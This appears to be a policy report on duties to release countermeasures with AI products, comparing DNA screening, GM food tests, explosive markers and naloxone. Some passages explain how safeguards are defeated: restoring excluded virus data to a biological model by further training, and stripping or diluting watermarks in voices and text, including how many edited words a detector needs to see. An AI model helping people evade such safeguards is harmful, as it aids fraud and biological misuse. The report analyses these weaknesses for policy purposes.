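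Leading American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 supporting a law that would require DNA synthesis screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). DNA companies that already screen have a commercial reason to sign, since they compete with firms that save money by not screening. For the AI companies, the law would place the duty on somebody else. That is probably the right place for it, because DNA companies can stop an order whichever AI model, if any, the customer used.

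### Why vaccines can't be released on the same day

Screening can stop some dangerous orders, but once people are ill, the response requires vaccines and drugs, which take much longer to provide than a software update. In 2021, a group advising the G7 governments proposed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of the world recognising a pandemic threat. For vaccines, "ready" means ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture.

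That target is very ambitious. The first Covid-19 vaccine to complete a large trial and win authorisation did so in Britain 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and earlier vaccines had taken years. Moderna's vaccine shows where the time went:

| Step | Days after the sequence was public |
|---|---|
| Design complete | 2 |
| First volunteer vaccinated | 65 |
| Final-stage trial begins | 198 |
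| US authorisation | 342 |

Better AI could shorten the design stage, but that stage took only two of the 342 days. On day 100, Moderna's vaccine was still in its first small safety trial. The 100 Days Mission would save time mainly through work done in advance, such as testing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and keeping factories and trial networks ready.

A vaccine trial also needs some participants to catch the disease. Moderna gave 30,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and waited until 196 had fallen ill, 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group. Because the groups were about the same size, the vaccine had prevented roughly 1 − 11/185, or 94%, of cases. Nobody can run such a trial against a pathogen that exists only in a freezer or on a computer. US regulators can accept evidence of effectiveness from animals instead, but they still require safety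 tests in people, and a company has to make the doses.

A law requiring a vaccine before anyone published a dangerous biological finding would usually amount to a ban. It would be even stricter for a design tool, which can produce thousands of proteins, because nobody could develop a remedy for each one. Biologists and their governments therefore rely on reviewing research in advance and withholding the most hazardous details.

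Governments can still prepare general defences without knowing what the next threat will be. When Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, in January 2025, a vaccine trial began four days later because doses of a candidate already existed. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) argues for shifting effort from filters to this kind of response, including factories that can quickly switch products. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help in a natural pandemic too. According to *Protein design, generative AI and biological security*, researchers have already used AI to design proteins that attach to flu viruses and the virus that causes Covid-19, which could lead to new treatments.

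### How developers release biological models

Developers of biological AI models have had no medical countermeasure to release, so they have mostly tried to limit what the models can do or who can use them. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data for Evo, a model that reads and writes DNA. In 2024, the company EvolutionaryScale removed data on viruses and certain toxins before training the public version of its protein model ESM3, and offered its largest version only through its own service.

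Excluding data from a model's training, like Moonshot's removal of hacking material from Kimi, works only until somebody puts the data back. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* reports that users have already restored excluded data to the first Evo model through further training. Exclusion also hinders defenders, since a model that has learned little about human viruses is less useful for designing vaccines against them. CSIS adds that only a handful of biological design tools have any such safeguards.

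Managed access avoids the problem as long as the developer keeps the model on its own computers. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, through a website in May 2024. Many scientists complained that they couldn't check or extend the published work. Six months later, DeepMind published the code and began giving the trained parameters to academics who applied. DeepMind may have had commercial as well as safety reasons for the restrictions, because its sister company Isomorphic Labs uses the technology to develop drugs. DeepMind has to trust the academics who receive the parameters not to pass them on.

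A developer that runs its own service can check both its users and their requests. NTI describes a safeguard that checks the structure and function of the target a user submits to a protein design tool, so it doesn't depend on a close match with a known sequence. Checking the target is also easier than judging an entirely new protein after the model has designed it.

Google DeepMind has also developed a countermeasure called SynthID Bio, which watermarks AI-designed proteins without impairing their function, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A DNA company with the matching detector could recognise an order that came from a participating design tool. So far SynthID Bio is a proof of concept. A missing watermark would not make an order safe, because many design tools are open source and don't add one. DNA companies would still have to screen every order, but a watermark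 could help them trace a suspicious design to the tool that made it. Unlike a vaccine, the watermark and its detector could be ready when the developer releases the model.

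## Detection and antidote duties outside AI

Since April 2004, the EU has required companies that want to sell genetically modified (GM) food to supply a method for detecting it. An international treaty makes manufacturers of plastic explosives add a substance that detectors can find. Several US states make doctors prescribe or offer naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, to some patients who take opioids. These duties are older than the AI detection laws, and they fall on different people:

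| Duty | In force since | Who has to act | Who uses the countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection method for GM food (EU) | 2004 | The company seeking approval | Government laboratories |
| Marking of plastic explosives (treaty) | 1998 | Manufacturers | Airport security and police |
| Naloxone alongside opioids (some US states) | 2017 in the earliest states | Doctors | Whoever is with the patient during an overdose |

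### A test for each GM food

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003* (2003) requires a company to get authorisation before selling a GM food or animal feed, and to include a detection method in its application. The company must also submit samples of the modified plant and its unmodified parent, so that a laboratory can check that the test reacts only to the modified one. The company can't keep the method confidential or use patents to stop inspectors from using it.

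The usual test is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to measure. Copying starts from two short pieces of DNA called primers. One matches the plant's own DNA and the other matches the gene the developer inserted, so the reaction works only where the two meet. Older techniques inserted genes at random places, which makes this junction unique to one product. Plants bred from that product inherit the junction. *Detection of food and feed plant products obtained by targeted mutagenesis* (2023), a report by the European Network of GMO Laboratories, gives the example of MON810, an insertion found in more than 250 maize varieties, all of which the same test can recognise.

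Food doesn't need a GM label if modified material got in by accident and makes up no more than 0.9% of an ingredient, so laboratories need to measure the amount. Each PCR cycle roughly doubles the DNA, so a sample with half as much modified DNA needs about one more cycle to reach the same level.

An EU reference laboratory, EURL GMFF, validates the developer's method before approval. It first reviews the data and tries the method itself. If the method is new, the laboratory then sends it to twelve national laboratories, chosen at random from volunteers, and publishes the results (EURL GMFF, 2024). The process is meant to take six months. A test that works only in the developer's laboratory should fail at this stage. In August 2026, the public list in EURL GMFF's *Method validations* contained 192 dossiers.

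The applicant pays €40,000, plus €65,000 if the method needs the full trial, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Note for the Payment of Financial Contributions* (2023). *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1981/2006* (2006) halves these fees for small and medium-sized firms, applicants from developing countries and some public research institutions. A small firm with one new plant therefore pays €52,500 if the full trial is needed, on top of what it spends developing the test.

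Officials can refuse an application that lacks a working test, and after approval they can check compliance by testing food and feed. *Long-term monitoring of GMOs in EU food and feed* describes a 2023 survey in which laboratories reported 74 products that contained authorised GM material above the threshold but carried no label. Most were animal feed. These products broke the labelling rules, but the EU had already judged the GM material in them to be safe.

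Companies that never apply for EU authorisation don't have to supply a test for their GM products, although the EU in principle tolerates no unauthorised GM material. In 2008, *Optimised padlock probe ligation and microarray detection of multiple (non-authorised) GMOs* reported that few detection methods existed for such products. Laboratories partly make up for this by looking for sequences that many GM plants share, such as a genetic switch taken from a cauliflower virus. If they find one that no authorised product explains, the sample may contain unauthorised material. According to *GMO analysis results from official food control laboratories in Germany*, inspectors found unauthorised material in 37 of 1,015 papaya samples, 4 of 678 linseed samples and 2 of 2,746 rice samples between 2017 and 2021. They couldn't conclusively identify the modified plant in either rice sample.

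The EU can put pressure on foreign producers by refusing their shipments. In April 2009, tests in Europe found unauthorised GM flaxseed in two 5,000-tonne shipments. *Genetics, structure, and prevalence of FP967 (CDC Triffid) T-DNA in flax* reports that Europe imported 80% of Canadian flaxseed before 2009, but only 20% in 2011. The Canadian industry then rebuilt popular varieties from clean seed and increased testing at every stage of production. The estimated share of GM flaxseed fell from 0.004%, or about 200 kg in a 5,000-tonne shipment, to 0.0001%.

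### When an edit looks like a natural mutation

Newer gene-editing techniques, such as CRISPR, can change a single letter of a plant's DNA and leave no foreign gene behind. In 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with such techniques were not exempt from the GM rules. Their developers therefore had to supply a detection method too, even if nobody knew how to make one.

An edited plant with no inserted gene has no junction for the primers to match. The test has to distinguish DNA sequences that differ by one letter, often in a shipment of mostly unedited plants. Researchers published such a test for an edited rapeseed, but others found that it could also react to ordinary rapeseed.

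Even a perfect test could detect only the changed DNA letter, not how it got there. The European Network of GMO Laboratories cites a natural mutation rate of seven in a billion per letter per generation in thale cress, a plant that geneticists often study. If a crop mutated at the same rate, a billion plants with two copies of each gene would include about 14 with a new mutation at any given position, and some of those mutations would match the edit exactly. Breeders have also used radiation and chemicals for decades to cause extra mutations, and the GM rules exempt the resulting plants. A DNA database can't prove that an edit is unique, because nobody has sequenced every plant and new mutations keep appearing.

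Inspectors also lose the shared sequences that help them find unauthorised products. If a developer outside the EU publishes nothing about an edited plant, European laboratories cannot detect it. By 2023, nobody had applied for EU approval of a food or feed plant made with these techniques. The detection requirement was one of several obstacles and may not have been the main one.

In June 2026, the EU changed the rule with *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), which divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants whose changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, within limits on the size and number of changes. These plants are exempt from the GM rules, so their developers don't have to supply a detection method, but they do need official confirmation of the plant's status. The Commission then lists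 the plant in a public database, and its seeds must carry the label "NGT-1" and an identification number. Farmers can use this information to avoid edited seed, but food made from the plants needs no such label.

All other edited plants fall into category 2, as does any plant edited to tolerate a herbicide, even if the edit changed only one DNA letter. Their developers must still supply a detection method. If a developer argues that no test can identify the plant or measure its quantity, the EU laboratory publishes an assessment of the argument. If the argument holds, the developer can meet adapted requirements instead. California's AI law also makes marking conditional on technical feasibility, but no laboratory checks a company's claim that marking isn't feasible.

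The law came into force on 16 July 2026 (Brunton, 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*), but according to the European Commission it will apply only from 17 July 2028. For category 1 plants, the EU has in effect replaced a test with a register. If a developer fails to register a plant, inspectors may be unable to prove the omission from the plant alone. Lawmakers could accept this weakness because they considered these plants about as risky as conventional ones.

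### Marked explosives

On 21 December 1988, a bomb hidden in a radio-cassette player destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. The bombers used plastic explosive, which was easy to mould and gave off so little vapour that dogs and machines had trouble finding it.

In response, governments agreed on a treaty under the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, the *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (1991), also called the Montreal Convention. It took effect in June 1998, nearly ten years after the bombing, and had 143 member states by April 2010, according to a profile by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2010).

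Each member state must ban the manufacture of unmarked plastic explosives. ICAO's *Administrative Package for Ratification of or Accession to the Convention* explains that manufacturers mix one of four listed substances into the explosive during production. Commercial trace detectors and dogs can find these substances, according to LegaCarta's summary of the convention, so security staff can look for the additive instead of the explosive.

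Members can update the list without negotiating a new treaty. In December 2005, they raised the minimum concentration of one additive, DMNB, from 0.1% to 1% of the explosive's mass.

An official can check compliance fairly easily at a factory by sampling a batch and measuring the additive. But the treaty has no international inspectors, so each government polices its own manufacturers.

Explosives made before the convention are a bigger problem. It gave each government three years after joining to use up, destroy or mark civilian stocks, and fifteen years for most military and police stocks. A country that joined in June 1998 could keep unmarked military explosives until June 2013, more than 24 years after Lockerbie. The convention also came too late for explosives that governments had already sold. In 1990, the Czechoslovak president Václav Havel said that the country's former Communist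 government had exported 1,000 tonnes of the plastic explosive Semtex to Libya, and that terrorists had enough to last 150 years.

The treaty doesn't cover home-made explosives, because nobody who makes a bomb at home will add a marker. The attackers in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016 used one such explosive, TATP. Airports therefore still need equipment that detects unmarked explosives. They have also greatly expanded the screening of checked bags since Lockerbie, which makes it hard to say how many attacks marking has prevented.

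### Naloxone with opioid prescriptions

Opioids kill by slowing breathing, and naloxone can restore it within minutes. In 2017, Virginia began requiring doctors to prescribe naloxone to patients at higher risk, such as those who take high doses of opioids or combine them with certain sedatives. Since 2019, California has required doctors to offer similar patients a prescription, which the patients can decline. These laws place the duty on the doctor, who knows the patient's dose and history, instead of on the company that makes the opioid.

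Sohn, Talbert and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Naloxone Coprescription Laws With Naloxone Prescription Dispensing*, examined retail pharmacy data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia. After adjusting for other factors, they found that pharmacies dispensed about 7.75 times as many naloxone prescriptions where the law required co-prescribing, an estimated increase of 214 a month. This suggests a baseline of only about 32 a month, so the ratio is large partly because doctors had rarely prescribed naloxone before. States that adopted a mandate may also have been more worried about overdoses and taken other steps that the study didn't account for.

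Ohio let pharmacists dispense naloxone without an individual prescription, under a protocol approved by a doctor, but didn't require anyone to prescribe it. *Association Between a State Law Allowing Pharmacists to Dispense Naloxone* found that naloxone orders rose by 2,328% after the change. This before-and-after figure comes from one state at a time when interest in naloxone was growing across the country, so it can't show that Ohio's approach worked better than a mandate.

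Sohn and colleagues counted prescriptions rather than deaths, and dispensing more naloxone doesn't necessarily prevent deaths. The drug has to be within reach during an overdose, and someone else usually has to give it because the patient is unconscious.

Other researchers have studied deaths under different naloxone policies, with mixed results:

- *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time* compared trends in all 351 Massachusetts municipalities. Opioid death rates fell over time in places where pharmacies began dispensing naloxone under a standing order, compared with places where they didn't.
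- *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* cites studies that linked naloxone access laws in general to 9–14% fewer overdose deaths. It adds that researchers know very little about which provisions matter.
- The economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee, in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), found no measurable net reduction in deaths and more opioid-related visits to emergency rooms.

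None of these results isolates co-prescribing, so nobody can use them to convert the extra prescriptions into a number of lives saved.

Co-prescribing also misses many of the people who die. *Vital Signs* reports that 47,600 Americans died of opioid overdoses in 2017, and that 36% of these deaths involved prescription opioids. The other 30,000 or so deaths involved illicit drugs, and dealers have no duty to supply an antidote. A co-prescribing law helps in such cases only if someone nearby has naloxone. In 2023, US regulators approved a naloxone spray for sale without a prescription, so people who use opioids without seeing a doctor can get it.

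Officials can check part of what doctors do by comparing pharmacy records for opioids and naloxone. But there may be no record when a patient declines an offer of naloxone, and pharmacy data can't show whether patients who received it kept it or threw it away.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The inserted gene that a GM food test detects is also what makes the product valuable, so a trader who removed it from GM soya would be left with ordinary soya. But a cloned voice can still fool a bank after a fraudster removes its watermark. The EU's experience is therefore weak evidence of how well a detection duty works when people try to evade it.

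Gene editing resembles AI-generated text more closely. A single changed DNA letter in a plant could come from editing or natural mutation, just as a short sentence could come from an AI or a person. But a long passage contains many small clues that a detector can combine, which may be why the best commercial detectors did well in Jabarian and Imas's tests. A laboratory looking for a one-letter edit may have only one clue, so its failure to identify the edit doesn't mean that long AI-written texts are undetectable.

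Customs officers can hold a ship and police can inspect an explosives factory, but there is no equivalent for an open-weight model, which people can copy around the world within hours. Getting unmarked plastic explosive means finding an old stock or making it, both of which are difficult and dangerous, whereas someone who wants an unmarked image can download a generator and switch off the watermark. Under the explosives treaty, governments could also wait for most old stocks to run out, but people can keep copying an old model indefinitely.

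Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose whoever supplied the drug, while the detectors that AI laws require need to recognise only one company's output. Dealers also have no reason to design drugs that resist naloxone, unlike forgers, who have a reason to defeat detectors. And a voice-cloning company can't know whom its customers will call, so it can't identify who needs protection the way a doctor can identify which patient needs naloxone. The nearest equivalent to naloxone is probably hanging up and calling back on a known number, which works whichever program cloned the voice.

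The GM food rule's requirement for independent testing could be applied to AI without much change. Under that rule, twelve independent laboratories test a new detection method before the product goes on sale, while companies that sign the EU's AI code test their own detectors. Six months of validation for every new model would be a long delay, but a company that keeps the same watermark across its models might need the full trial only once, and then a shorter check at each release.

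## When a co-release duty reduces harm and when it backfires

A test that twelve laboratories have validated still prevents no harm if nobody runs it. The cases so far differ most in how many people have to act once a countermeasure exists.

| Countermeasure | Who must act | Adoption lag | Works on other developers' products? | Can outsiders check success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector for AI images and sound | Every platform, bank or person with a suspicious file | Unknown | No | They can test the tool, but nobody has measured its effect on fraud |
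| Software patch | One vendor, then every user | Over two months for many WannaCry victims | Yes, it closes the flaw to every attacker | Yes, by repeating the attack |
| Early access to a model that finds flaws | About 200 organisations, and the maintainers of 680 open-source projects | After seven months, maintainers had patched 12% of reported flaws | Yes, once someone fixes the flaw | They can check public repairs, but not yet the effect on attacks |
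| DNA screening update | Four software developers and the DNA companies that use their tools | About ten months, including the repair | Yes, whichever design tool the customer used | Yes, by resubmitting the redesigned sequences |
| Test for a GM food | The applicant and government laboratories | None after approval | No | Yes, in a trial before approval |
| Marker in plastic explosives | Manufacturers and member governments | Up to 15 years for military stocks | Yes, except for home-made explosives and old stocks | They can test factory batches, but can't count prevented attacks |
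| Naloxone | Doctor, pharmacist, patient and bystander | Unknown | Yes, for any opioid | They can count prescriptions, but studies of deaths conflict |

The DNA screening update does best on these measures. Few companies had to install it, and it works whichever AI model produced the design. Detectors for AI content do worst, because they depend on the largest number of people and recognise only one company's output. The table doesn't rank the countermeasures by harm prevented, because nobody has measured that for most of them.

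### An illustrative model of delay and adoption

A simple calculation shows how the release date and the adoption lag interact. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose misuse of a new voice cloner would cause 100 units of harm a month for 12 months, or 1,200 in total. A countermeasure blocks 80% of the harm wherever people have deployed it. Adoption takes six months on average, and the share of people who have deployed the countermeasure t months after it becomes available is 1 − e^(−t/6), which is 15% after one month, 39% after three and 86% after twelve.

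Each month of full deployment would prevent 80 units of harm. If the countermeasure arrives d months after the product, and the mean adoption time is m months, the partial deployment over the year adds up to

(12 − d) − m × (1 − e^(−(12 − d)/m))

months of full deployment. The first term is the time for which the countermeasure exists, and the rest is what slow adoption takes away.

If the countermeasure arrives three months late, this comes to 9 − 6 × (1 − e^(−1.5)) = 4.34 months, so the countermeasure prevents 80 × 4.34 = 347 units and leaves 853. If it arrives with the product, this comes to 12 − 6 × (1 − e^(−2)) = 6.81 months, so it prevents 545 units and leaves 655.

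| Countermeasure arrives | Mean adoption time | Months of full deployment | Harm over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months late | 6 months | 4.34 | 853 |
| At release | 6 months | 6.81 | 655 |
| Three months late | 1 month | 8.00 | 560 |
| At release | 1 month | 11.00 | 320 |

Co-release therefore reduces harm by 198. Keeping the three-month delay but cutting the mean adoption time to one month reduces harm by 293, partly because the adoption time was longer than the delay to begin with. Month for month, shortening the delay helps more. Starting from the worst case, making the countermeasure available one month sooner reduces harm by about 64 units, while cutting the mean adoption time by one month reduces it by about 39. But a co-release duty can remove only the three months of delay and does not shorten adoption.

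Giving defenders the countermeasure three months before release reduces harm to 492, because 39% of them have deployed it before any misuse begins.

Coverage matters just as much. If the countermeasure works on only half the misuse, because the other half involves other companies' programs, a month of full deployment prevents 40 units instead of 80. Harm is then 1,200 − 40 × 4.34 = 1,026 with the delay and 1,200 − 40 × 6.81 = 928 with co-release. The gain from co-release halves, from about 198 to 99. It would shrink further if fraudsters moved to programs the countermeasure doesn't cover.

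The model assumes that misuse starts at full strength on release day and that attackers never learn to evade the countermeasure, so it probably overstates the countermeasure's benefit in the later months. It also assumes that early adopters are no more exposed than late ones. If the banks that lose the most to fraud install a detector first, real harm will fall faster than in the model.

### Conditions for success

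A co-release duty helps most when the countermeasure requires something only the developer has, such as the secret key to Gemini's text watermark. It would have made no difference to December's cryptographic weaknesses, because the replacement standards were already public.

Whether the duty reduces harm also depends on whether others deploy the countermeasure. The DNA screening update went into software that companies were already using. But WannaCry's victims hadn't installed a free patch, and many of the volunteers who received Project Glasswing's reports lacked the time to act on them. Where adoption is this slow, lawmakers would do more good by requiring organisations to deploy the countermeasure, or by paying them to do so.

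A countermeasure that works only on one company's products is effective only if the law also binds nearly all of that company's competitors. The EU can nearly achieve this for GM food because it can refuse shipments, but border checks can't stop people from downloading an open-weight model. Patches and naloxone don't need such broad coverage because they address a weakness in the victim's computer or body rather than a feature of the attacker's product.

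The countermeasure must also be hard for attackers to remove or avoid, which is true of the inserted gene in GM soya but not of the watermark in a cloned voice. Finally, someone other than the developer must be able to test whether the countermeasure works. OpenAI published its 2023 classifier's error rates, so outsiders could see that it was too weak to rely on, but a company with more to lose might not have published them.

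By these standards, one of the most promising uses of a co-release duty is to make developers of protein design tools send sample designs to screening companies before release. No law yet requires this. Only the developer can provide samples that early, and few other companies would have to act. The resulting update to the screening software would also work on designs from similar tools, and outsiders could test it. A duty to supply a detector for cloned voices meets the condition that the developer holds the missing piece, in this case the key, but does poorly on most of the other conditions.

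### False reassurance from missing labels

A duty that doesn't meet these conditions may achieve little, but it can also do harm. Experiments have measured two of the possible harms, false reassurance and the liar's dividend, but not with the detectors that the AI laws require. Researchers have also measured how much evaders learn from a detector. The evidence on token compliance is indirect, and the warnings about delayed products and secret development are mostly conjecture.

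When people see warnings on some items, they may assume that somebody has checked the others. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a note saying that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the note lowered the average rating of the headlines that carried it from 0.220 to 0.187, but raised the average rating of the other false headlines to 0.229.

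In the second experiment, 1,568 people were asked which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw a conspicuous red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false headlines. Another group saw those stamps and also "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true headlines.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | Both stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
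| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

With "FALSE" stamps only, sharing fell by 13.7 percentage points for stamped false headlines and rose by 6.4 points for unstamped false ones. If fact-checkers stamp a share s of all false headlines, the average change is −13.7s + 6.4(1 − s), which is zero when s is about 32%. Below that level, the stamps increase the sharing of false news. Pennycook and colleagues reach the same conclusion but add that the effect may be weaker if people know that fact-checkers miss most headlines. Their participants were paid survey-takers making hypothetical choices, so the threshold on a real social network could be quite different.

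Unlike these stamps, AI labels describe how a picture was made, not whether the story is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested the labels by having 1,354 people in the United States and the EU judge 24 social media posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. For false claims with AI images, participants gave the right answer 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people who saw labels in their feed also believed more of the false claims that came with ordinary photographs, and fewer of the true claims that came with labelled AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true from false than people who saw no labels, though the difference was barely significant and the labelled group included some people who saw deliberate labelling errors.

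Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with AI labels on headlines didn't find that the labels increased belief in unlabelled headlines. Studies of text disagree about whether labels change how people judge even the labelled items. In a British sample, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels lowered perceived accuracy but didn't significantly change support for policies or concern about misinformation. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found no significant effect on persuasion, judged accuracy or willingness to share, although nearly 95% of participants believed the labels about who wrote the messages.

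All these experiments used visible labels, while California and the EU require a tool that people consult when they are suspicious. Nobody seems to have tested how people interpret "no mark found". The risk will probably grow in January 2027, when large platforms in California must start telling users whether a file contains provenance data, because many fakes will contain none.

One remedy is to label genuine content too, since the "TRUE" stamps eliminated the implied truth effect. California's rule for cameras, which starts in 2028, should work similarly. But the "TRUE" stamps also reduced sharing of true headlines that lacked one, from 40.9% to 35.2%. An honest photographer whose old camera doesn't label photos could lose credibility in the same way.

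### The liar's dividend

People can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a genuine recording. Chesney and Citron (2019) pointed out in *Deep Fakes* that a person caught on a real recording can call it a deepfake, and that this excuse becomes more believable as the public learns how convincing deepfakes are. They called this benefit the "liar's dividend". A co-release duty might increase it, because every announcement of a new detector reminds people that anyone can fake a recording.

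The required detectors can do little to refute a liar who calls a genuine recording fake. They look for a mark, which a genuine recording lacks, but so does a fake from a program that doesn't mark its output. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) makes the same point about text, where failing to find a mark doesn't establish that a person wrote it.

A liar could even use a detector's result as evidence that a real photograph is AI-generated. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 1000* (2026), describes how someone can have a generator add a watermark to a real picture without otherwise changing it. A politician's staff could do this to a damaging photograph, circulate the marked copy and invite journalists to check it with the detector.

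In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured how well false denials work, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a real politician's scandal or watched it on video. Some then read a statement from the politician calling the story fake. Among those who had read about the scandal, the denial raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a median participant to about the 58th percentile. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable. In one experiment, the share who believed that the politician had made the reported offensive remark fell from 44% to about 36%.

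The denials increased support in only one of four tests against video. They also had no consistent effect on trust in the media, and a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain. These results are reassuring, but the last surveys took place in November 2022, and fake video has become much more convincing since then. Schiff and colleagues measured the liar's dividend but didn't test whether the existence of a detector makes denials more believable, so the claim that a co-release duty would increase the dividend is a conjecture.

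Defenders of provenance metadata reply that a camera can sign a recording as it is made, so an honest person can answer the liar. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models how this affects people whose genuine recordings are unsigned. Suppose that 10 of every 100 political recordings are fake and that no fake carries a valid signature. If no genuine recording is signed either, an unsigned recording has a 10% chance of being fake. If half of the 90 genuine recordings are signed, the unsigned ones include 45 genuine recordings and 10 fakes, and the chance rises to 18%. If 90% of the genuine recordings are signed, only 9 remain among the unsigned, and the chance rises to 53%.

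Signatures would thus eliminate the liar's dividend for signed recordings but increase it for unsigned ones. This usefully pushes politicians' offices and news organisations to sign what they publish, but it hurts a witness in a war zone who films a crime on an old phone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), an article on international criminal trials, gives the example of a commander confronted with a video of an unlawful order who says that the audio was cloned. The article argues that such a claim can help the defence procedurally even if the judges reject it, but doesn't measure how often this happens.

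### Token compliance

A company may technically comply by supplying a nearly useless countermeasure. New York City's law on automated hiring is a discouraging precedent. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use hiring software to publish an independent audit of how often the software selects people of each race and gender. But employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), only nineteen audits appeared in the first six months. Nobody knows how many employers should have published one, but nineteen seems very few for a city of more than eight million people.

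The AI detection laws make this kind of avoidance harder, since anyone can see whether a provider offers a detection tool. The tool's quality is harder to enforce. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) criticises Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act for giving no guidance on what "reliable" and "effective" mean for systems that can answer the same prompt differently each time. The EU's Code of Practice added tests a few months later but didn't set a maximum error rate.

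The gap between marking and detecting can be large for text. The Code requires signatories to watermark passages of more than 200 tokens. In the watermark that Google and Anthropic use, each word's score generally depends on that word and the four before it. If someone replaces 10% of the words at random, the chance that all five remain is 0.9⁵, so about 59% of the scores survive. The detector can't distinguish these from the rest, so it averages them all, and the signal shrinks to about 59% of its former strength.

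Random variation in an average falls with the square root of a text's length, so the detector needs 1/0.59², or about 2.9, times as much text to reach the same confidence as before editing. If 200 tokens were just enough before, about 570 are needed afterwards. Replacing a quarter of the words raises the requirement roughly eighteenfold. In a simulation, Delbianco and colleagues found that passages of around 200 tokens may be too short for a definite answer after ordinary editing. A company can therefore mark every passage the Code requires while its detector misses many of them.

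Nemecek and colleagues worry that watermarking could become "an empty compliance ritual" if no institution can check what companies say about it. No one has shown that this has happened. Outsiders could test only one promise about Claude's watermark on the product itself, that it adds no hidden characters, and that promise held up. Researchers can't yet test most of the others this way.

To make poor quality visible, Delbianco and colleagues propose that providers publish a certificate before release stating the languages, text lengths and kinds of editing for which their detector works. The detector would return "watermark supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive", with separate limits on how often it wrongly attributes a text to the provider and how often it wrongly rules the provider out. The provider would keep recalibrating the detector after release. A company with a weak detector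 could still comply, but its tool would return "inconclusive" so often that users would notice.

### Countermeasures that teach attackers

Attackers learn from the tools that defenders use against them. Milis and colleagues measured this for text watermarks, and software patches have the same drawback.

Releasing a countermeasure early can still be worthwhile even if doing so makes it somewhat easier to evade. In the illustrative model, a countermeasure that arrives three months late and blocks 80% of the harm prevents 347 units. One that arrives on release day gets the equivalent of 6.81 months of full deployment, so it prevents more if it blocks at least 51% of the harm (347/681). A public detector would easily stay above that threshold if it helped only a few more forgers evade it, but it might fall below if forgers could check every edit against it until it no longer flagged the forgery.

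Developers can also reduce what attackers learn without delaying the countermeasure, by limiting queries or by reserving the most sensitive material for vetted users, as the DNA screening team did.

### Delayed products and development kept internal

If a countermeasure isn't ready, a strict duty delays the product. Suppose that in the model the countermeasure will take three more months whatever the law requires. Postponing the product until then cuts the year's harm from 853 to 553, because it prevents three months of unprotected misuse at 100 units of harm a month. But honest users also lose the product for those three months, so the delay is worthwhile only if the product would have done them less than 100 units of good a month.

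That may be true of a model that finds security flaws better than nearly all human experts, but it is unlikely to be true of an ordinary image generator. If a competitor the law doesn't cover sells an equivalent product meanwhile, the delay prevents less harm, though customers also lose less. A duty that applies to all generators will delay many products for little benefit, unless the countermeasure is cheap and quick to supply. Watermarks and their detectors often are, since a developer can reuse them from one model to the next. No study seems to have measured whether the California or EU law has delayed a product.

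A duty can harm useful products without delaying them. In the committee's analysis, Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, warned that some people with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy use AI voices in place of natural speech. Marking those voices as generated could misrepresent words the person composed and reveal their disability to anyone who checks the recording. California's exemption for assistive technology meets this objection, but only until 2029.

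The last worry is that developers will avoid the duty by not releasing their most capable models. A duty that starts at release doesn't cover a model that only the company's own staff use. A company could sell reports on the software flaws its model finds without releasing the model. Defenders elsewhere would have no early access to it, and independent researchers couldn't study it. This is conjecture, and there is no documented case of a developer keeping a model internal to escape a detection duty. The temptation should be weak for image and voice generators, which earn little until customers can use them, but stronger for models whose results are valuable on their own.

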